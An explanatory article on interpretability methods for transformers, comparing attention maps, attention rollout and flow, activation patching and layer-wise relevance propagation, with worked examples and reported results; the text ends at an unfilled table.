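# Why mechanistic interpretability moved from aggregated attention maps to causal patching

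## What attention maps and interventions measure

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained neural network's internal numbers, which steps turn an input into an output. Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Much of it comes from people in AI alignment, who want to know whether a model reaches its answers in the way its developers intend. Researchers can record what happens inside a model as it runs, often displaying the record as a map of which input words received the most weight. They can also change an internal value during a run and see how this affects the output.

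### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", a competent model continues with "Rome". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets non-experts run interpretability experiments, and uses this prompt with the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. That model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, the last of which is "um".

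The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An activation is any intermediate value in a run, such as the residual stream at layer 20 at the token "um".

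After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The prediction "Rome" comes from the vector at the last position, "of", so information about the Colosseum must move there from the "Colosseum" positions to affect the answer.

Each layer has two parts, and only one of them moves information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. Attention does the moving. In models that generate text, a causal mask restricts it so that a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, define attention as

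$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

To compute attention at the position "of", the model multiplies the residual stream there by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the residual stream at every permitted position by two other learned matrices to get a key and a value for each. The dot product of the query with a key scores how well the two match. The model divides each score by the square root of d, the length of the query and key vectors, to stop the scores from growing with that length, which would make training harder. The softmax function then makes the scores positive and scales them to sum to one. These are the attention weights, and the output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by them.

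A layer computes attention several times in parallel, using separate matrices each time. Each of these computations is an attention head, and the original transformer had eight per layer. A head's attention pattern is its full table of weights, with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

The attention pattern covers only half of what a head does. Written out for one receiving position i, the head's contribution to the residual stream is

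$$h_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$$

where x_j is the residual stream at position j, A_ij is the attention weight from that position, W_V produces the value, and W_O converts the result back to the size of the residual stream. Queries and keys enter only through A. Values enter only through the product of W_O and W_V. Elhage and colleagues call the first part the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit: the QK circuit settles where the head attends, and the OV circuit settles what it copies from there.

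Elhage and colleagues studied tiny models with no MLPs, and in the one-layer ones they could read a head's behaviour directly from its weights. Because where a head attends is separate from what it copies, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". What the head copies depends on "keep" alone, so it adds the same mixture of "mind" and "bay" whether the current word is "in" or "at".

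Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied nearly the same Colosseum sentence, with "country" in place of "city", in Pythia-2.8b, which is much larger than those toy models. They split each head's direct effect on the logits by the token it came from. Some heads, which they call subject heads, attend from the last position to "Colosseum" and copy its attributes, such as Italy or Rome. Relation heads attend to "is in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries, including Spain as well as Italy, largely regardless of the landmark.

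Subject heads copy information about the subject regardless of the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still adds to the score of "basketball". Its attention pattern would accurately show a strong weight on the name, but a reader could easily mistake this for the retrieval of a nationality. The patterns were still useful here. Chughtai and colleagues sorted heads by their effect on the logits rather than by their attention, and where a head attended still matched its type well.

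The size and direction of the copied vector matter too. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) expresses a token's share of an attention output as the product of the attention weight, the length of the copied vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the first token of the prompt and 0.2 on "um", and the copied vectors point the same way, with lengths 0.1 and 3. The first token then adds 0.08 and "um" adds 0.6, so "um" supplies almost nine-tenths of the output with a fifth of the attention. In the paper's Llama-3.1-8B examples, the first token likewise takes a large part of the attention and contributes very little.

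### One prompt, two measurements

A heatmap scores each input token, or each patch in an image model, and displays the score as a measure of importance to the output. The simplest heatmap for the Colosseum prompt takes one head's row of attention weights for the final "of" and colours each word by its weight. It shows exactly how much weight that head gives each token at that position.

Researchers are rarely interested in just one head, though. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers with 64 heads in each, so the final position alone has more than five thousand rows of weights. Combining them into one heatmap requires a rule, such as attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. Researchers can also make a heatmap without the attention weights, by tracing the output score backwards through the network. Or they can run a series of experiments, deleting each word in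 turn and colouring it by how much the output changes. Readers therefore cannot tell from a coloured sentence alone what kind of evidence it is based on.

Unlike an attention map, an intervention measures what the output would be if an activation were different. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) formally defines an intervention as replacing the function that normally computes a variable in the network with a constant, leaving every other function unchanged, and recomputing everything downstream.

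Lincroft and colleagues do this to the Colosseum prompt. They first run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save the residual stream at "Tower" in layer 20. Then they run the Colosseum prompt and, at layer 20, overwrite the vector at "um" with the saved one. The model now answers "Paris", even though the prompt still contains "Colosseum". This is a minimal example of activation patching. They chose "um" because, according to earlier work that Chughtai and colleagues build on, the early MLP layers add known facts about a subject to the vector at the subject's last token, before any later word specifies which fact is needed.

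Lincroft and colleagues point out that the result supports only the conclusion that the model's answer depended on information at that site. The swap does not establish that the information is only there, or that the same site matters for another pair of prompts.

The source prompt for a patch has to differ from the original prompt in the particular respect being tested. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that an activation in the Colosseum prompt carries several facts at once, such as that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a location. Overwriting the activation with zeros disturbs all of them. Overwriting it with the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest, while a source prompt in Italian would test for the language instead.

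Patching can make an important component seem unimportant if the replacement output has nearly the same effect as the original. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the top few relation heads, average performance did not fall, and they concluded that those heads do not depend on the subject, here a landmark. The heads still raise the correct country's score, but because their output hardly varies with the landmark, the patch leaves that effect nearly unchanged. Interpreting a null patching result therefore requires looking at the prompts used, much as interpreting a high attention weight requires looking at what the head copied.

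### Why watching a run differs from changing it

Suppose a researcher records thousands of runs and finds that some activation in layer 40 is large whenever the model names an Italian city. Later layers may use that activation to produce the answer, or an earlier layer may add information about Italy to the residual stream that separately causes both the large activation and the answer. The recordings could look the same either way. If the researcher sets the activation to a new value without changing the earlier layers, the answer changes only in the first case.

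Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out this difference with the "ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose lowest rung is association and whose second is intervention. Evidence from one rung does not license claims on the next one up. The usual measure for the second rung is the indirect effect, which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write as

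$$IE = m(x \mid z=z_1) - m(x \mid do(z=z_2))$$

Here x is the prompt, z is the activation, and m is a measure of the output, such as the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". In the first term, z has its natural value z₁. The "do" in the second term means that the experimenter set z to z₂, rather than selecting runs in which z happened to have that value. If m is 4 in the ordinary run and −1 after the patch, the indirect effect is 5.

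Such experiments are easier to run on neural networks than on most other objects of study. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, noting that researchers can measure and set every variable in a network with perfect precision.

An attention weight is part of the model's computation and not merely correlated with it, since it multiplies the corresponding value vector. But recording the weight doesn't show whether the result affected the output after the MLPs and all the later layers had acted on it.

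There is some disagreement about whether patching reaches the third rung of the causal ladder, which concerns counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened in one particular run. Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary patching stops at the second rung, because a counterfactual also needs a model of the hidden factors behind that run. This objection seems weak for a raw activation. Geiger and colleagues treat a network as a deterministic causal model, and on that view rerunning it with one value changed answers the counterfactual question. The objection is stronger for claims about concepts, such as "the model would have said Paris had it represented a different landmark", because they also require evidence that the patched vector represents the landmark and nothing else that matters.

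### Faithful and plausible explanations

Either measurement can be used to explain why the model output "Rome". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. A heatmap that highlights "Colosseum" is plausible because a person would pick that word, but that is not evidence for or against its faithfulness.

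Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, although the heatmaps had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. To illustrate the possible harm, they imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but wrong account of its basis.

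They read a heatmap as a testable claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the decision than others. This claim usually comes with an assumption, which they report but do not endorse, that each part contributes independently of the rest. The assumption often fails in language. In "not bad", for example, the contribution of "bad" depends on "not", and one score per word cannot show that dependence.

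They also expect strict faithfulness to be out of reach, because any explanation simplifies and so loses something. They would rather researchers ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and particular inputs. That standard applies to patching as well as heatmaps, since an explanation based on patching results also simplifies and can also be persuasive but wrong.

Vaswani and colleagues wrote in 2017 that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and attention maps soon became a common way to explain what a transformer had done. Many researchers who study model internals now start by changing an activation and measuring the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) calls this change in method a paradigm shift. It is less clear how much of the shift came from evidence that attention maps were unfaithful and how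 much came from researchers wanting to answer a different question.

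## Attention rollout and attention flow

An attention weight in a transformer's first layer refers to an input token, because the vector at each position still represents only the token there. Later layers attend to vectors that already contain information from other positions. In the Colosseum prompt, a head in layer 21 that attends to "um" receives a blend of that token and whatever twenty layers of heads have copied to its position. A late layer's attention pattern therefore doesn't directly show which input tokens the layer draws on.

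Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace late attention back to the input tokens using only the attention weights. In a small model they trained, the weights above the third layer were almost uniform, and they suspected that by then the vectors at different positions carried much the same information. To address this, they proposed attention rollout and attention flow, which both treat the model as a graph with a node for each position at each layer and edges weighted by attention. The two methods differ in how they combine the weights along a route from a late layer to the input.

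### Rollout step by step

The calculation starts by averaging the attention patterns of a layer's heads into one matrix W, whose rows still sum to one.

To account for the residual stream, Abnar and Zuidema write the update for a layer as V + WV, or (W + I)V, where V holds the vectors at all positions and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of W + I sum to two, so they halve it:

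$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

Finally, they multiply these adjusted matrices from the top layer down to the input:

$$\tilde{A}=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

In attention rollout, the heatmap for a position is that position's row in the product of the layers' attention matrices. Each score in the row sums the contributions of all paths between the position and an input token. A path's contribution is the product of the attention weights along it. Attribution graphs later used similar sums over paths.

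Take two tokens and two layers, with a causal mask, so that the first token attends only to itself. The second token's attention weights are (0.6, 0.4) in layer 1 and (0.2, 0.8) in layer 2. Mixing in the identity matrix gives

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

Two routes lead from the second token at the top to the first token at the bottom. One moves to the first token in layer 2 and stays there in layer 1, with weight 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The other stays at the second token in layer 2 and moves to the first in layer 1, with weight 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Rollout adds these weights, so the second token's heatmap is (0.37, 0.63), whereas the last layer's raw attention gives the first token only 0.2.

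To study one head, Abnar and Zuidema multiply its attention pattern by the rollout of the layers below, where the heads are still merged. Tracing the same head number through every layer instead would wrongly assume that heads never exchange information.

### Attention as flow through pipes

Attention flow keeps the graph and the adjusted weights but treats each weight as a capacity, like the width of a pipe. An input token's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and the chosen position at the top. No edge can carry more than its capacity, and the amount leaving each intermediate node must equal the amount entering it. A single route can therefore carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge allows.

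In the example, the route that crosses in layer 2 carries 0.1 and the route that crosses in layer 1 carries 0.3, so the first token scores 0.4. The second token has one route, with capacities 0.9 and 0.7, so it scores 0.7. The scores add up to 1.1 because the method computes each token's maximum separately, and both calculations use the edge of capacity 0.9. Flow scores therefore aren't shares of a total, although they can easily look like shares in a coloured heatmap.

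Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. For a model with d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema put the computation on the order of d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for flow. Doubling the prompt length therefore multiplies rollout's computation by four and flow's by sixteen. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, suggest shrinking the graph by skipping or averaging layers, or by merging tokens such as "predict" and "ed".

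Some researchers hoped that flow would have a firmer mathematical basis. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that flow scores are Shapley values, which divide a joint payoff among players by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. Metzger and colleagues found that the proof is flawed because tokens can compete for capacity further along the network. In the two-token example, the first token adds 0.4 when it joins alone but only 0.3 when the second token is already using the shared edge, so its Shapley value is 0.35, while its flow score is 0.4.

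Metzger and colleagues get round this by defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' separate flows, which, they admit, trivially makes each flow a Shapley value. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, also point out that when all the tokens share one flow, the best solution is often not unique. Here a total flow of 1.0 could give the two tokens 0.3 and 0.7, or 0.4 and 0.6. They add a penalty term that selects a single solution. All of these results concern how to divide attention flow, though, and a fair division of attention need not match what each token contributed to the answer.

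### The original experiments

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small encoder (a transformer without a causal mask) that had six layers of eight heads each. Given the start of a sentence, it predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural, with an accuracy of 0.96. For "the key to the cabinets", it had to use "key" rather than "cabinets". The model made its prediction from a special classification token, so the heatmaps came from that token's row.

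As a reference, they used blank-out, a form of leave-one-out that replaces each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measures the change in the probability of the correct answer. On 2,000 test sentences, the rank correlation between the blank-out scores and the final layer's heatmap was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

But raw attention in the first layer already reached 0.69. Rollout scored much higher than the last layer's raw attention but barely higher than the first layer's, which doesn't require multiplying attention matrices across layers. Rollout at layer 1 scored only 0.32, even though adding the identity matrix at that depth raises just one entry in the heatmap, the classification token's own. In sentences this short, the rank of one token can apparently change the correlation a lot.

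When the reference was input gradients (how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each token's vector), the final-layer correlations were closer together, at 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On just 100 samples, the correlations with input gradients were close to zero, at 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The standard deviation across samples was about 0.2, far larger than the gaps between methods.

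The worked examples for attention rollout and attention flow were more encouraging but also ambiguous. For "the article on NNP large systems" (NNP stands in for a proper noun), both methods gave high scores to the subject "article" and the misleading plural "systems", and the model answered correctly. The heatmap cannot distinguish a word that helped the model answer from one that pushed it toward the wrong answer.

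### What the calculation leaves out

That ambiguity arises because every number in a rollout is zero or positive, so rollout can't show that a word counts against an answer. The calculation also never uses the output scores. A sentiment model's heatmap would be identical for "positive" and "negative", and would stay the same if someone swapped the two labels in the final classifier. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes this limitation but still applies rollout, with the same half-and-half formula, to a vision transformer.

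Averaging the heads assumes that they matter equally, so a head whose output is close to zero affects the heatmap as much as one that dominates the layer. The expression V + WV also ignores the OV circuit, because it treats attention as if it copied vectors unchanged. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of this omission in BERT by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the transformed vector that the head copies. The separator token that marks the end of a passage receives very large weights, but its transformed vectors are small, and the two tend to offset each other (a rank correlation of −0.69). Heads seem to attend to the separator when they have nothing useful to collect. Common words also had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones, a pattern that the attention weights did not show.

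Rollout assigns half of each attention block's output to the residual connection, but this share is a guess. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They split each block's output into the part from other positions and the part from the position itself, and compared the lengths of the two vectors. Rollout's formula implies that about 48% comes from other positions. The measured average was 18.8% in BERT-base and 16.2% in RoBERTa-base, a related model. For individual tokens in BERT-base, it ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%.

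This error compounds because rollout multiplies the layers' attention matrices, so rollout greatly exaggerates how much the tokens mix. If all 12 layers of BERT-base had the measured average ratio, the path that never leaves its own position would keep about 8% of the total weight. With the ratio used in rollout, it would keep about 0.03%.

Rollout also leaves out the MLPs and the normalisation steps that rescale vectors between components. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, note these omissions and conclude that rollout describes how attention spreads and is not a causal explanation. They also examine how repeated multiplication changes the heatmaps, using the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows. When the coefficient is small, every position has nearly the same heatmap. In the two-token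 example, it falls from 0.7 after one layer to 0.63 after two. In the transformers that they trained to predict age from blood chemistry and similar data, the rows grew more alike with depth. Products of such matrices can converge for purely mathematical reasons, so this similarity is not evidence that the model has learned anything.

### Early tokens in text generators

Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour the first tokens in a decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text. They recommended correcting for how many positions each token can attend to. Their experiments did not include a decoder.

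The two-token example shows how the bias arises. The first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. Adding ten more layers with the same pattern as layer 2 lowers the second token's share of its own heatmap from 0.63 to 0.22. The first token's share rises to 0.78, although the second token gives it no more than 0.2 of its raw attention in any added layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives the same drift towards early positions for deep networks with causal masks.

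Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested the fixed half share on decoders with up to 176 billion parameters. They compared the rollout for the last position with a gradient-based measure of each position's influence on the next token. To score the difference between the two profiles, they calculated how far, on average, the weight would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the prompt's length. The fixed half share gave an average score of 0.60, only slightly better than the 0.62 from ignoring the residual stream. When they estimated each layer's share from the lengths of its vectors, the score fell to 0.09. Rollout then reproduced the measured pattern, in which the start and end of a prompt usually have more influence than the middle.

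This is a clear success for rollout, but for a different purpose. Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts, and for some models they removed the influence of the words from the attention scores. Their result is about which positions matter on average, while a heatmap for a single prompt has to show which words mattered in that prompt.

Rollout can produce other distortions in decoders. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival method for generative models, found that rollout produced large artefacts on the last two image patches, perhaps because of the causal mask. It also judged attention flow too computationally demanding for large language models.

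### Better weights on the same graph

Many later methods keep rollout's multiplication but change the numbers being multiplied. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) started from Kobayashi and colleagues' vector lengths and added the components of BERT's layers one at a time. They fine-tuned BERT on film-review sentiment (SST-2), on judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and on hate speech (HateXplain). Then they correlated each heatmap with gradient × input, which multiplies each token's vector by the output's gradient.

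| What the method multiplies across layers | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, half share for the residual (plain rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, half share for the residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the layer's first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
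| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Most of the gain comes from using vector lengths and the true residual vector. In the fifth row, adding one more real component of the model brought the correlation back down to roughly the level of plain rollout. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two normalisations in a BERT layer have opposing extreme weights. They suspect that these partly cancel, and that including only one therefore does more harm than leaving out both.

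Gradient × input is itself a heatmap, however, and agreeing with it is weak evidence of faithfulness. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, used deletion tests instead. Their method, ALTI, scores a copied vector by how close it lies to the attention block's output:

$$c_{ij}\propto\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\right)$$

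Here y_i is the output at position i, T_i(x_j) is the part of it that came from position j, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A long vector that points away from the output scores zero, whereas a measure based on length alone would rate it highly. ALTI then multiplies these scores across layers, as rollout does.

Removing the highest-scoring tokens from SST-2 sentences lowered BERT's confidence by an average of 0.074 using rollout's scores, 0.174 using GlobEnc's and 0.317 using ALTI's. GlobEnc did worse than gradient × input, which it had closely matched and which reached about 0.2. ALTI still gives no separate scores for each possible answer. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) extends ALTI to translation models, again keeping rollout's graph and changing only the edge weights.

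Gradients can make an attention heatmap depend on a chosen output. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht multiply each attention weight by the gradient of that output, discard negative products, and use the average over heads as a capacity in attention flow. The resulting heatmap still can't show evidence against the output. Relevance-weighted rollout, which grew out of relevance propagation, also includes gradients in the matrix product.

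*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) measures mixing by changing the model, using a method called Value Zeroing. The method sets one token's value vectors to zero within a layer and records how much the layer's outputs change. The result includes the effects of the layer's MLP and normalisation, but it covers only one layer at a time. The paper still uses rollout to get scores for the whole model.

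### Keeping the vectors

A single number per pair of positions can't record direction. Two copied vectors of equal length may reinforce each other or cancel out, and once a method has reduced each to its length, no later multiplication can recover the difference. For this reason Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, the same group that had built GlobEnc on rollout, abandoned it. They write the vector at each position as a sum with one term for each input token,

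$$x_i=\sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}$$

and pass all the terms separately through every layer, including the MLPs and the final classifier. Each token ends up with a positive or negative contribution to each possible answer, and the contributions add up to the model's actual scores.

The MLPs are the difficult part because their activation functions are nonlinear, so the output for a sum is not the sum of the outputs. DecompX divides each unit's output by its input to get a slope, then multiplies every token's term by that slope. The terms add up to the exact output, but each token's share depends on this rule. Suppose a unit passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero (BERT's function is a smoother version). If one token contributes 3 and another −4, the input is −1 and the output is zero. The slope is also zero, so DecompX assigns zero to both tokens, even though removing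 the second would raise the output to 3.

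## Relevance propagation through transformer layers

DecompX splits each vector into one term per token and carries the terms forward to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) makes a similar division backward, starting with an output score and splitting it among earlier and earlier units until it reaches the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) notes that LRP was originally designed to score single pixels in image classification.

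### From the output backward

The researcher first chooses a score to explain, such as the logit for "Rome", and treats that number as the total relevance. Choosing the logit for "Paris" instead would give a different heatmap, whereas rollout gives the same heatmap for every answer.

In a linear layer, unit j computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z_j = Σ x_i w_ij. The standard LRP rule gives each input a share of the unit's relevance in proportion to what it added to that sum:

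$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

Here R_j is the relevance that has already reached unit j, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit's two inputs contribute 8 and −3, so that its value is 5, and the unit has relevance 10. The inputs then receive 16 and −6, which add up to 10. Keeping the total the same from layer to layer is called conservation in LRP, and it makes the scores of the input tokens add up to the logit. In practice they don't add up exactly, because some relevance goes to the constants (biases) that many layers add to their outputs.

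LRP passes relevance unchanged through an activation function, which has one input and one output. It therefore shares a limitation with DecompX. When opposing contributions leave a unit's output at zero, the tokens that made those contributions get no relevance through that unit.

In a purely linear network, an input's relevance, x_i w_i, equals its leave-one-out score, which is the amount the output drops when x_i is set to zero. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents this as the main attraction of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every token, while LRP needs one forward and one backward pass. In a nonlinear network, however, the two scores may no longer match.

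### Why attention breaks the total

An attention head multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. If a single weight is 0.5 and a single value is 4, the output is 2. Gradient × input, which multiplies each quantity by the output's slope with respect to it, assigns 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the weight and 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the value. These scores add up to 4, twice the output. For the scores to add up to the output, a method has to divide the 2 between the weight and the value. The multiplication does not determine the split, because setting either factor to zero removes the whole output.

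*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) derives the error for a whole attention head. Under a simplifying assumption, gradient × input changes the total relevance by an amount that depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the vectors the head copies. The head computes the scores from those same vectors, so the covariance is unlikely to be zero.

Normalisation layers lose more relevance. Doubling every entry of a vector leaves its normalised version almost unchanged, so the slope in that direction is close to zero and gradient × input passes back almost no relevance. Ali and colleagues show that the fraction passed back is ε/(Var + ε), where Var is the variance of the vector's entries and ε is a small constant in the layer. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001, that fraction is about one millionth.

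Residual connections cause a different problem, which is that the proportional rule can produce very large individual relevance scores even when their total is right. For example, an entry of 1 in the residual stream may be the sum of 101 from below and −100 from the current layer. If the entry's relevance is 1, the rule passes back scores of 101 and −100, which still sum to 1.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* used LRP on a transformer only to rank attention heads, so its backward pass stopped at the heads. Three later methods propagated relevance all the way to the input, and they differ mainly in how they treat the product of attention weights and values.

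### Relevance, gradients and rollout

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) kept rollout's multiplication across layers but replaced the attention weights. Its method assigns a relevance of 1 to the target class and 0 to every other class, then propagates relevance backward through non-negative contributions only. At residual connections and matrix products, it rescales the relevance of the two inputs so that their sum equals the relevance of the output. In the example above, the weight and the value would get 1 each.

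This gives a relevance R for every attention weight. They also compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each weight, ∇A, and multiply the two head by head. They drop the negative products, average the rest over the heads, and add the identity matrix for the residual connection:

$$\bar{A}=I+\mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}}\left(\nabla A\odot R\right)^{+}$$

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. Multiplying these matrices across layers and reading the classification token's row gives the heatmap.

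The gradient makes the heatmap specific to a class. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the method produces one map for each animal. Chefer and colleagues found that plain LRP's maps for different classes were nearly identical, even though LRP depends on the target class in principle.

They tested the method on a vision transformer by masking the pixels of ImageNet photographs in order of score and averaging the model's accuracy as the masked share rose from 10% to 90%. Masking the highest-scoring pixels first gave an average accuracy of 17.0% with their heatmaps, 20.1% with rollout's and 41.9% with plain LRP's (lower is better). Masking the lowest-scoring pixels first gave 54.2% with their heatmaps and 53.1% with rollout's (higher is better).

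Most of the improvement over rollout did not require multiplying across layers. A variant that used relevance and gradients from only the attention block nearest the output, without rollout, got 18.0% when the highest-scoring pixels were masked first.

Chefer and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with human outlines of the objects. Their method again beat rollout, classifying 79.7% of pixels correctly against 73.5%. This tests plausibility, since a model can recognise a boat partly from the water around it, which lies outside the outline. They note that it isn't clear whether a good heatmap should cover the whole object or only the few places that decided the label.

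Because the method drops negative products, it can't show evidence against a class. Its scores also no longer add up to the logit, because each is built from a relevance multiplied by a gradient.

### Holding attention constant

Ali and colleagues avoid the double counting by treating the attention weights as fixed numbers during the backward pass. Later papers call their method CP-LRP. With the weights fixed, attention is a linear layer, and the proportional rule applies to each entry of the value vectors:

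$$R(v_j)=\sum_i \frac{A_{ij}v_j}{\sum_k A_{ik}v_k}\,R(o_i)$$

where v_j is the value at position j and o_i is the head's output at position i. In the example with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4, all of the relevance goes to the value. Queries and keys get none.

CP-LRP therefore propagates relevance through the OV circuit but not the QK circuit. If a word matters only because it steers a head's attention towards another word, it receives no relevance through that head. Later work on attribution graphs froze attention in the same way.

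Ali and colleagues also treat the scaling factor in each normalisation layer as a constant. The method takes only a few lines of code, which mark these quantities as constants and then run ordinary gradient × input.

CP-LRP was tested on film reviews by replacing every token with a marker for an unknown word, restoring the tokens from most to least relevant, and tracking the probability of the correct class. On SST-2, the area under the resulting probability curve was 0.908 for CP-LRP, 0.847 for gradient × input, 0.713 for rollout and 0.664 for a random order. The normalisation rule alone gave 0.907, and the attention rule alone gave 0.855. On IMDB, which has longer reviews, the attention rule alone did slightly worse than plain gradient × input (0.911 against 0.920). Most of the benefit came from the normalisation rule, although later debate has concentrated on attention.

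They also used the method to look for bias in a public sentiment classifier. Men's and women's names had similar distributions of relevance, but the names that contributed most to a positive classification were mostly common Western male ones, such as "lee" and "barry". "Chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" were among those that contributed most to a negative one. This gives an auditor a useful lead but doesn't prove bias, because the text came from film reviews, where a name like "coen", also near the positive end, may reflect particular directors' reputations.

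### Sending relevance through the softmax

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted queries and keys to receive relevance as well. They divide the relevance of a product equally among its factors, so the weight of 0.5 and the value of 4 get 1 each. For the full matrix product O = AV, the attention weight from position j to position i receives

$$R(A_{ij})=\sum_p \frac{A_{ij}V_{jp}}{2\,O_{ip}+\varepsilon}\,R(O_{ip})$$

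where p runs over the entries of the value vector. The values get the other half by the same formula, summed over receiving positions instead. The attention weights' half then goes back through the softmax to the raw attention scores z:

$$R(z_j)=z_j\left(R(A_j)-A_j\sum_k R(A_k)\right)$$

Another equal split divides each score's relevance between the query and the key.

The softmax rule does not conserve total relevance. Suppose two attention scores both equal 1, so each weight is 0.5, and the weights have relevance 0.6 and 0.2. The scores then receive 0.2 and −0.2, and the total falls from 0.8 to zero. Achtibat and colleagues accept this because a softmax over N scores outputs 1/N for each position even when every score is zero. They treat that part of the output as a built-in bias that absorbs relevance as other biases do. The argument is reasonable, but conservation is a much looser guarantee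 if the bias can absorb all the relevance, as it does in this example.

The heatmaps were evaluated by removing tokens or image patches from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measuring the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area is better, and a random order gives an area of about zero.

| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2-7B, IMDB | Llama 2-7B, Wikipedia | Flan-T5-XL, question answering |
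|---|---|---|---|---|
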